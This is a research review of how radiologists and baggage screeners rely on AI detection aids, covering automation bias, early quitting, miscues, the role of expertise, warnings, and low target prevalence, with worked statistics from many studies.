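In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that radiologists performed better with an assistant. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the assistant. The chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer got a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy woman (the area under the curve) was 0.97 with the assistant and 0.93 without it. The radiologists reported 87% of cancers with the assistant and 82% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Specificity and reading time hardly changed.

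With the assistant, radiologists looked at the region of the tumour for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the assistant's marks are in the right place. If the tumour lies in the part of the breast that the radiologist now skips, the same habit produces a search error.

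The two mammography studies are compatible, because average detection over all cancers can rise while detection of the cancers the software misses falls sharply. Suppose the software misses 20% of cancers and radiologists' detection of those falls by 32 percentage points. They would then miss about 6 more cancers in every 100, but a rise of only 8 points in their detection of the other 80% would offset this. A hospital that measures only overall sensitivity could therefore see an improvement and never learn that its radiologists had become worse at catching the software's misses.

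Marks do not always narrow the search. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes from the start found lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also spent more time on the image and covered more of the lungs. A box may prompt radiologists to compare the marked area with the rest of the lungs, or the pilot study may simply have produced an unusual result.

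Eye tracking is also limited because people can look straight at something without noticing it. In one experiment, researchers pasted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans that radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Most of the radiologists (83%) failed to report the gorilla, and many of those who missed it had looked directly at it. So an operator may look over the whole image and still miss an object that the machine failed to flag.

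CASRA may provide eye-movement evidence for baggage screening. It has recorded how long screeners look at threats with and without software that marks knives and guns, and said it would share the findings once it had analysed the data.

### The search ends early

An operator who finds nothing in an image must decide when to stop searching, and marks on the image can make them stop sooner. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people, most of them online, to find a letter T among Ls on a background that imitated breast tissue. One display in three contained a T. For one group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of those displays and a harmless L in the rest. For a second group, the circle marked the T only 25% of the time. A control group saw no circles.

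When a usually reliable circle was on the wrong letter, people found the T only 42% of the time, compared with 63% in the control group. With unreliable circles they found it 62% of the time, so a wrong mark did harm only when people had reason to trust the marks. Response times suggest that people with reliable circles stopped searching early. On displays with a circle but no T, they gave up after 3.3 seconds on average, while the control group took 4.4 seconds on the same displays.

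Overall, the reliable circles still raised the share of Ts found from 63% to 78%. The experiment didn't test what happens when a machine misses a target and flags nothing, because displays without a circle never contained a T.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), included silent misses, in which a tumour was present but nothing was flagged. Their participants were volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, who had no medical training but learned to recognise tumours that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. In some experiments they looked for one particular tumour, and in others for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. A red box marked 60% of the tumours correctly, marked the wrong spot for 20% and was absent for the other 20%. The table gives the share of cancers that participants missed when 2% of images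 contained one.

| | One known tumour | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box, assistant in use | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| No assistant at all (separate group) | 10.2% | 20.0% |

In the left-hand column, people did worse when the assistant left a cancer unmarked than when it made a wrong mark, and those with the assistant missed two and a half times as many unmarked cancers as people who had never had one. Kunar and colleagues call this overreliance. But in the right-hand column, people did worst when the assistant made a wrong mark, and those with the assistant missed slightly fewer unmarked cancers than those without it. They also reported a mass on 32% of clean, unmarked images, compared with 13% for people without the assistant, so they may have found more cancers only because they reported masses more often.

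In both columns, people with the assistant took about a quarter less time to clear an unmarked image than people without it (0.67 seconds against 0.93 for the known tumour, and 1.4 against 1.8 for the range of masses). This looks like early stopping, although practice probably explains part of it, at least for the range of masses, where people with the assistant judged five times as many images. Radiologists spend far longer than a second or two on a mammogram, so these figures are better evidence that early stopping can happen than of how much it matters in a clinic.

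### Miscues at the checkpoint

The wrong-place boxes in Kunar's experiments are miscues. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues studied how miscues affect professionals, this time using ordinary bags rather than electronics with bombs inside. They analysed results from 99 certified screeners, who each judged 534 X-ray images containing a total of 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. A simulated explosives detector framed 48 of the bombs and also placed a frame in 32 images without a bomb. One group saw all these extra frames in harmless bags, another saw them all in bags that held a gun or a knife outside the frame, and a third saw an equal mix.

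Screeners whose detector produced miscues (misleading frames) missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives. In the group whose detector produced nothing but miscues, only half the knives were in a bag with a misleading frame. If the frames affected no other bags, detection of the knives in those bags fell by about 16 points. Miscues had no clear effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise.

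The group with only miscues had an advantage that real screeners lack, because whenever a frame had no bomb behind it, there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners noticed this and kept looking. In the mixed group, where such a bag might contain no weapon, screeners did no better with knives than the miscue-only group, although only 8 of the 32 knives had a misleading frame. Either each miscue did more harm in the mixed group, or the confusion also affected how screeners searched other bags.

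Miscues did not change response times. This seems to count against the idea that screeners stop searching early, but examining a framed harmless area may leave them less time for the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues recommend using eye tracking to find out. They also expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints, where targets are much rarer than the 24% in their test.

### Silence raises the evidence demanded

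A silent machine also tells the operator something. With the detector from the earlier examples, which finds 75% of targets and raises false alarms on 9% of clean images, silence makes a target 3.6 times less likely (in odds) than it was before the machine examined the image. An operator who takes this into account should ask for stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory gives the size of the adjustment. With H and F for the machine's hit and false-alarm rates, and d′ for the operator's discrimination, the best criterion rises by:

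Δc = ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)] / d′

This assumes that the targets the machine misses look the same to the operator as those it finds. An operator with a d′ of 2 who finds 76% of targets when working alone would, after the adjustment, find about 52% of the targets the machine missed, while looking just as carefully. If the machine found 95% of targets and raised false alarms on 5% of clean images, the figure would drop to about 22%. A sensible operator will therefore catch a smaller share of the machine's misses as the machine improves.

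The formula contains neither prevalence nor the cost of a miss, so caring more about misses doesn't change how much an operator should raise the criterion when the machine flags nothing. Someone who thinks a missed bomb is a thousand times worse than a needless search should start from a much lower criterion, and therefore find more bombs, but should still raise it by the same amount.

Taib and colleagues found that operators reported fewer cancers and wrongly reported cancer in fewer healthy women, as this mechanism predicts. A person who demands more evidence should also report fewer harmless spots, but Kunar's volunteers reported more of them on unmarked images than people without an assistant did. Experienced radiologists may mostly become more cautious and novices mostly more hasty, but comparing two such different experiments can only suggest this.

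### Searching as if alone

In Huegli's 2025 experiment, the screeners and the detector together found 90–93% of the bombs. The detector had framed only 75%, so the screeners must have found at least 60–72% of the bombs it missed. Huegli and colleagues take their results as evidence against complacency and point out that nobody could become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms were correct.

That argument works better for alarms than for silence, because an operator can distrust a machine's alarms and still feel safe without one.

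More likely, the screeners caught so many unmarked bombs because they had to search every bag for guns and knives anyway, and would come across bombs on the way. Software that covers all prohibited items removes that reason to search.

People might also check less carefully because they know that a machine or a colleague is checking too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women after a first opinion from either software or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the software. So these radiologists did not simply defer more to machines than to people. The software's errors may have been easier to spot, though, since it wrongly reported cancer more often than the human first readers did.

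In the best-known general explanation, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) trace both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine seems to handle well to the others. Because the machine is rarely wrong, nothing bad happens, and the operator learns to check even less. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note that Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both phenomena to overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's reliability warrants.

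This account fits cockpits and control rooms well, but a radiologist reading mammograms has no second task competing for attention. A review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite still found automation bias in single tasks such as cancer detection. Gommers's eye-tracking data suggest that the account could also cover these cases, because attention can shift within an image, from the unmarked part to the marked part.

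### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how the operator treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the operator accepts the machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, which they regard as excessive deference, the operator has taken in the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Neither label applies if the operator could not reasonably have obtained or recognised the evidence, for example because of an impossible workload.

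The cancers in Taib's study pass that test on the whole, since operators working alone found a median of 71% of them. It is harder to say which form of bias made operators miss more with the software. The weak form applies if an operator never looked at the tumour, and the strong form if the operator looked, suspected cancer and then dismissed it because the software hadn't flagged it. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether each operator's gaze rested on each missed tumour, and ideally what the operator thought of it before seeing the software's output.

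Some experiments do record that first opinion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one by Pesapane and colleagues, in which radiologists saw deliberately wrong advice sometimes before their own reading and sometimes after it. They followed the advice in 65 of 180 cases when it came first, and abandoned a correct reading in 61 of 180 when it came second. The second result is close to the strong form, because these radiologists had already examined the image and reached the right answer.

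Experts sometimes defer to software when their own judgement is right. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own judgement for the software's, and in 38 of those cases they had been right. Deferring may still be sensible for a radiologist who is unsure of a reading and knows that the software is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's real capabilities, however confident the operator feels.

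Deferring to the software did more harm than good, since it led to those 38 errors and the other 29 changes improved the estimate. One would expect this from people who trusted the software too much, although 38 to 29 is close to an even split. The 38 errors alone wouldn't establish bias, because a reasonable decision to defer can still turn out wrong.

### When is it reasonable to rely on the machine?

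Gommers gives a practical argument for relying on AI in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Overreliance could lead to missed cancers, Gommers says, but several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do, so the risk of wrong information is relatively low. Searching unmarked tissue also leaves radiologists less time for difficult cases.

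Complacency means checking the machine less than its actual error rate warrants. To show it, a researcher has to work out how much checking that error rate warrants and compare it with how much operators do. A missed target is not enough to prove complacency, and neither is a fall in detection when the machine flags nothing, because the formula above predicts that fall even for a perfectly attentive operator.

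By that standard, the operators in Taib's study relied on the software too much for the images in front of them. Of the 20 examinations in which it found nothing, or nothing relevant, 14 (70%) showed cancer. This was a slightly higher proportion than in the set as a whole, so the lack of a relevant finding was no reason to think cancer was absent. But the operators could hardly have known this. If they assumed that the software worked as well as it does in ordinary screening, their reliance was reasonable, even though the assumption was false. A test in which the software erred at its everyday rate would be fairer, but would need thousands of images to include enough misses.

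In Moher's experiment, once people had seen that a reliable circle was on a harmless letter, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20%, compared with 43% for an unreliable circle and 33% for a display in the control group. When asked afterwards to estimate the first two chances, participants answered 23% and 37% on average, which is fairly close. (The researchers give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including those where it marked the T.) People who searched less after a reliable circle were therefore responding to a real difference in the odds.

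Participants did not respond equally in both directions, however. After an unreliable circle, a T elsewhere was more likely than in the control group, but people did not search longer or find more. Moher and colleagues also point out that a thorough search after a reliable circle would only have taken participants more time. Volunteers who want to finish an online task may accept missing a letter to save a second, but an airport would not accept missing a bomb for the same reason.

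Researchers could use several methods to help separate reasonable reliance from complacency. They could change the machine's error rate without announcing it, but let operators see the results of their decisions. Operators who rely on the machine reasonably should adjust after a while, unlike complacent ones. Researchers could also reward operators heavily for each target found, which should make those who were only saving time search longer. Counting false alarms would let them calculate d′, which stays the same if an operator has only become more reluctant to report targets but falls if the operator skips parts of the image.

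Part of the effect may be involuntary. Moher and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Kunar and Watson told participants to ignore the marks entirely. The participants made fewer errors when the marks were wrong, but the marks still influenced them.

### AI models that answer only the question

General AI models that read text and images can in principle report anything they recognise, unlike the detectors at checkpoints, but a narrow instruction can stop them from doing so. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous condition, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can quickly kill. The models mentioned the dangerous condition practically every time when told to report all significant findings, but in 8% to 53% of cases, depending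 on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. Two of the models never mentioned either object, although they usually reported the star when asked to describe everything in the image. Shin tested three larger models on 24 of the written cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always left out the danger, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases even with a narrow instruction. So a narrow task doesn't necessarily make a model leave out the danger.

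Shin argues that people, like models following instructions, can miss a danger when they are asked about something else, and cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when the question was whether the patient had melanoma. An operator checking a model's output often has the same question in mind as the model. A radiologist who asks about a nodule gets a competent report about the nodule, with no sign that anything is missing, and then checks the image with the nodule in mind. The radiologist and the model would then tend to miss the same things, although Shin tested only models and not radiologists working with them.

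The cases were artificial and other AI models judged the answers, so the percentages don't indicate error rates in a hospital. But the omissions were easy to correct. Shin had a second model re-examine 24 cases with an open-ended instruction to look for omissions, and it found the missing danger in all of them. On 24 matching cases without a danger, it raised three false alerts, none of which reported an emergency.

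## What expertise does an operator need, and how far does it protect against the machine's errors?

An operator can draw on both skill with the images and knowledge of the machine to check an assistant. Skill with the images means recognising a target at an odd angle, under other objects or in a cluttered bag, and recognising harmless things that resemble it. Knowledge of the machine means knowing what its developers built it to find, how often it errs, and on which images. A person can have one kind of expertise without the other. A veteran screener may not know that the explosives detector does not detect knives, and the engineer who built the detector might not recognise a bomb in an X-ray.

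### What makes a target hard to find

Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, in *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (2008), began with threat image projection records from a large European airport, covering 16,329 inserted threats and about 700 screeners. Screeners missed more threats when the item appeared at an unusual angle or when other objects covered it. Dark, dense areas in the bag had a small effect, while clutter and bag size had no detectable effect.

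In a controlled test, 200 screeners from five European sites then judged 1,024 bags, each once with a threat and once without. The absolute correlation of d′ was 0.70 with the difficulty of the item and its view, 0.58 with overlap, 0.22 with dark areas, and less than 0.1 with clutter and bag size. The 0.70 figure is partly circular, because the researchers scored the difficulty of each view by how well screeners found the same item in the same view in other bags. It shows that an item that is hard to find in one bag tends to be hard to find in another when seen from the same angle, but it doesn't separate the effect of the angle from that of the item.

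Screeners with more hours of computer-based training also had a higher d′ (a correlation of 0.63). Nobody assigned the hours at random, so the better or keener screeners may have trained more. But training seemed to help most with bombs and difficult views, where beginners have the most to learn, which suggests that practice had a real effect.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of 5,717 screeners over four years. Detection improved steeply up to about 50 hours of training and more slowly after that. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. At that minimum, a screener needs about four years to reach 50 hours, not counting the initial course.

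Screeners can learn which items are dangerous and what they look like in an X-ray, but some of the skill is hard to teach. The ability to rotate an object mentally, or to pick one shape out of several overlapping ones, differs between people and stays fairly stable within a person. Schwaninger and colleagues therefore recommend testing applicants for these abilities as well as training screeners. Overlap and awkward angles are also common causes of the detector's misses, so the bags where the detector is most likely to miss something are often the hardest for people too.

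### Harmless look-alikes

To reject a false alarm, an operator has to recognise the marked object as harmless. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested how much the object's appearance matters in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020). They asked 120 psychology students to find guns and knives in X-rays of bags with a simulated assistant. For half the students, the assistant's false alarms fell on objects shaped like weapons, such as part of a suitcase's roller that resembled a gun. For the other half, they fell on objects such as a plastic box. The assistant was equally accurate for both groups, but sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 in the group with weapon-like false alarms and 2.57 in the other.

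If developers improve a detector so that it no longer frames plastic boxes, most of its remaining false alarms will be on objects that look like weapons. The operator will see fewer false alarms but find each one harder to reject. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend more training, and suggest that screeners practise with everyday objects as well as prohibited ones. Their experiment didn't test whether such training works.

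### Who gains from an assistant?

The 2019 experiment compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never screened baggage. Half of each group worked with an assistant that was right 75% of the time. It always raised an alarm when a gun or knife was present, but sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm on a clean bag. The assistant improved the students' d′ but not the screeners', although the difference between these effects was just short of statistically significant. Students with the assistant still did much worse than screeners without it.

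The screeners complied with 76% of the assistant's alarms and the students with 58%. When the assistant raised no alarm, which in this experiment always meant that the bag was clean, the screeners agreed 96% of the time and the students 88%. The researchers suggest that screeners are better at estimating how reliable the assistant is. A simpler explanation is that they are better at seeing weapons, since anyone who judges the bags correctly will also agree with most of the alarms and all of the all-clears. The experiment is therefore good evidence that screeners are more skilled at reading the images, but only weak evidence that they know more about the machine.

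A much larger study in American breast screening also found that less specialised operators gained more. McCabe and colleagues (2026) studied 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists before and after their clinics introduced software from DeepHealth. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the specialists' rate with the software (4.76). The general radiologists also recalled more women for further tests (10.4%, up from 9.06%). The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

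Years of practice are a poor guide to expertise here, since the general radiologists had a median of 19 years and the specialists only 11. The specialists' expertise probably came from their training in breast imaging.

*Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a statement from DeepHealth, describes a workflow in which another expert reviews the case if the software flags an examination as suspicious and the radiologist does not recall the woman. The general radiologist may therefore have dismissed some of the additional cancers before the expert caught them, so the results do not show that the software made general radiologists as good as specialists at checking its output. A cancer that the software misses does not trigger this review, so only the first radiologist can catch it. The study had no data on missed cancers.

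Other changes between the two study periods could also have affected the results. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, an abstract of the same research, gives the period without the software as September 2021 to May 2022 and the period with it as August to December 2022. The radiologists knew about the expert review, which may have made them more willing to recall women.

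### Wrong advice

Researchers have to give experts wrong advice to find out whether expertise protects against the machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. An assistant suggested a grade for each image, and the suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, gives the share of correct grades.

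| Radiologists | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | about 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | about 80% | 45.5% |

When the machine's advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. The three experience groups performed alike when the advice was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the machine got right would see no difference between beginners and experts.

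The drop from 80% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because right advice had presumably helped. If a very experienced radiologist would have graded 60% of the images correctly alone, right advice raised the score by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. These figures don't include performance without advice, so the actual size of each effect is unknown. A wrong grade also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

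In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without it. The software gave a false alarm on half the scans. The table gives results without the software and then with it.

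| | Less than a year in neuroradiology | Board-certified radiologists | Board-certified neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm spots rated certainly normal (of 30) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Seconds per scan | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

With the software's marks, the beginners found every aneurysm, but they also became suspicious of healthy arteries and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 without the software. Overall, the false alarms did not change the neuroradiologists' ratings. The software had marked loops, small branches and funnel-shaped widenings, which are normal anatomy that a neuroradiologist sees often. Recognising them as harmless takes the same skill as recognising a suitcase part that looks like a gun.

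Each level had only three radiologists, so one unusual reader could have skewed its results. The experts' resistance may also apply only to false alarms, because Kim and colleagues did not test cases where the software missed an aneurysm. The neuroradiologists worked almost a quarter faster with the software. Many of the nine readers assumed that the maker had tuned it for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. If the neuroradiologists saved time by searching the unmarked arteries less carefully, experience would not have protected them from a miss. Taib's breast-screening operators were also experienced, but the software still made them worse at finding the cancers it had missed.

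Experience may well protect operators better against the machine's false alarms than against its misses, because a false alarm directs the expert to a familiar structure. But the evidence for this difference comes from separate experiments on different organs, and none of them compared both kinds of error at every level of experience.

### Students and radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an assistant that both missed abnormalities and reported ones that were not there. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. They judged whether each examination of an arm or hand showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, and then its verdict. The software had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12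 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

After the software gave its verdict, students said they had changed their minds in 33% of cases and qualified radiographers in 19%. When the software was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' by 4.3, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups gained about the same, 13 and 15 points. So the radiographers seem to have resisted some of the software's wrong advice while still benefiting from its correct advice.

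The evidence for this is thin. The overall difference in accuracy between students and radiographers was not statistically significant, each person read only three examinations, and 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. Before they saw any feedback, participants were right only about half the time, no better than chance, so they showed little expertise under these conditions.

Before any feedback, participants were right on 62% of the examinations that the software got wrong, and on 49% of those it got right. The software's errors were therefore mostly on images that people found easier. This is ideal for a human check, because the person can often correct the machine, yet accuracy on those images still fell once people had seen the software's answer.

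### Seeing the right answer and acting on it

An operator can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists graded breast images and recommended next steps with the help of an AI risk estimate. When the estimate was wrong and the trainee had graded the image correctly, the trainee still changed the recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Trainees gave a wrong grade but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

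Fear of blame may be one reason. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another pointed out that referring doctors are uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so a radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the software. More practice with images will not remove these pressures, so a hospital would have to make it safe for staff to overrule the machine.

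### Warnings

If experience with images gives only partial protection, knowledge of the machine might supply the rest. The simplest way to provide that knowledge is a warning. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on volunteers with no medical training. The mammograms and red boxes were like those in Kunar's 2017 experiments, with the same mix of correct, misplaced and missing boxes.

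In the first experiment, half the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The rest read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Both groups made about the same errors.

The second experiment used blunter instructions. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, and the other that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Half the images in these two experiments contained a target. When Kunar and Watson reduced that to 10%, which is higher than the real prevalence, the warning still cut false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

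In both experiments, the warning did not measurably reduce how often operators missed objects in images where the machine had drawn no box. Its effect on false alarms may also be smaller than it appears. The comparison group was encouraged to use the boxes, and no group received neutral instructions, so the encouragement could explain part of the difference. An employer would also find it hard to justify buying a product and then telling staff to ignore it.

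The review for ultrasound staff describes a similar failure among professionals. Clinicians who read chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even though they had heard that the system was unreliable.

### Stated accuracy

Operators might do better if they are told what share of targets the assistant finds than if they are only warned that it makes errors. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, asked 645 people without medical training to search 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed cancer. Most participants had an assistant that put a red box on 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of these participants read the percentage beforehand.

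People who knew the system's accuracy missed just as many cancers as those who did not. They raised more false alarms when the accuracy was 33% or 67%, but not when it was 83%. Across all three versions they had a lower d′, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from its absence. Kunar and colleagues warn that telling people how accurate a system is may lead them to trust it too much.

The figure was also easy to misunderstand. It gave the share of cancers that the assistant would mark, but an operator looking at a box needs to know the share of boxes that mark a cancer. The two shares are very different because the assistant also put a box on 47 of the 188 healthy images. The shares in the last column follow from the number of images of each type.

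| Figure that participants read | Boxes shown | Boxes on a cancer | Share of boxes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 67% | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 83% | 58 | 10 | 17% |

Someone who took "83%" as the chance that a box was right would have overestimated that chance nearly fivefold. This misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the additional false alarms, because it should have had the strongest effect at 83%, where there were none. People who learned that the machine finds only a third of cancers may instead have begun to report more suspicious spots on their own, without trusting the boxes at all. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly either, since the effect was larger at 67% than at 33%. To decide between the two, we would need to know whether the additional false alarms were on images with or without a box, but the main comparison combines these images.

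Setter's radar analysts, who were professionals, also knew how accurate their assistant was, and the figure mainly changed how readily they reported targets.

### Explaining where the machine fails

A single accuracy figure applies equally to every alarm, so it does not help an operator tell correct alarms from false ones. To do that, the operator needs to know which visible features of an image are associated with the machine's errors.

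Suppose that 27 of every 100 alarms from an explosives detector are true. An operator who knows only this has to treat all 100 alike until the image provides a clue. Now suppose that 50 of the alarms are on food and only 2 or 3 of those are true, which leaves 24 or 25 true alarms among the other 50. An operator who knows this can take the alarms on other items much more seriously. This invented example shows why knowing where the machine fails could improve d′, whereas knowing how often it fails mainly shifts the criterion.

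Chavaillaz and colleagues tried a simple version of this in their experiment with look-alikes. Half of the students read an explanation that the assistant can mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look similar. Reading this did not improve their d′. They took longer to confirm a weapon (1.59 seconds instead of 1.37), and those with the less reliable assistant also took about a second longer on bags without a weapon.

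The explanation was true but of little use. Every object the machine frames has some weapon-like features by its measure, so the students learned that they should be careful but not where. They may not have needed the reminder, because students generally underestimated the assistant's accuracy, by about 10 percentage points with the less reliable version and about 20 with the more reliable one. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer, interactive training with examples and feedback.

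Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly assigned 33 real screeners to receive basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items. The detailed group scored higher on a knowledge test. All the screeners then looked at X-rays with correct and incorrect suggestions from the software and tried to explain them. The detailed group did not show better understanding on this task. With about 16 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is plausible that screeners can know facts about the software without being able to explain what it does with a particular bag. The researchers suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions, or letting screeners practise with it.

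General education about AI doesn't guarantee that operators will catch its errors either. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had completed AI literacy training. The trial was about physicians with that training, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

### What a checker has to be able to do

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, proposes a syllabus of nine skills for working with AI and stresses that none of them is about finding the cancer. Trainees would learn to ask which patients and equipment the training data came from, distinguish a score from a probability, write down every disagreement with the software, and notice when they are reading faster than usual.

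These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has tested the syllabus, and the experiments on expertise give more support to the skill it leaves out. An operator first has to be able to find the target and tell it from its look-alikes without help. Large studies of baggage screeners link training to better detection, and the experiments with wrong advice suggest that people who read images better are harder to mislead. But the studies compared people who already differed in experience, so we can only infer that training an operator would make them better at catching the machine's errors.

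The operator also has to search the parts of the image that the machine left unmarked. Long experience did not ensure this in Taib's study, and neither did the warnings in Kunar and Watson's experiments. The operator must also stand by a correct reading when the machine disagrees, which the trainees in the breast-imaging simulation often failed to do. None of these experiments tested a way to teach it.

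Operators most obviously need to know what the machine cannot find, but whether this knowledge helps them catch its errors is untested. A screener who knows that an explosives detector does not look for knives has a reason to keep searching after clearing the object it framed. Researchers could easily test the effect by teaching one group of screeners what the detector cannot mark, having a second group practise on bags where it has failed, and giving a third group neither, then counting how many new misses and miscues each group catches.

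## Does relief from routine work leave more attention for the hard cases?

Skill and knowledge help only if the operator has enough attention for the images that need it. An assistant is supposed to free that attention by handling the routine images, so that the operator can spend the time saved on the difficult ones. This works only if the machine saves time, the operator spends that time on hard cases, and those cases include the machine's errors. The last condition is hard to meet, because an image with a tumour that the software misses ends up among those that look easy.

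Relief from routine work also changes how often operators see a target and how many images they have to judge per hour. Both affect how many targets people miss, even without an assistant.

### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. The volunteers judged one set of 2,000 images, 2% of which contained a tool, and another set of a few hundred, half of which did. They missed a larger share of the tools in the first set and raised fewer false alarms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) attributes this mainly to a shift in criterion, in which people demand more evidence before reporting something they seldom see. In a later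 experiment with very common targets, the criterion shifted the other way.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts show the same effect. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at one hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

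The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinic miss rate is based on only 15 missed cancers, but all 15 were possible to see. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of them, and at least one found each of the other eight.

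These rates give a criterion c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a shift of 0.44. Going from 1% prevalence to 50% multiplies the odds of cancer by 99. An observer who adjusted fully to that change, and weighed misses and false alarms the same way in both settings, would shift by about 3. The radiologists seem to have made only a small part of that adjustment, but it was still enough to more than double their misses in the clinic.

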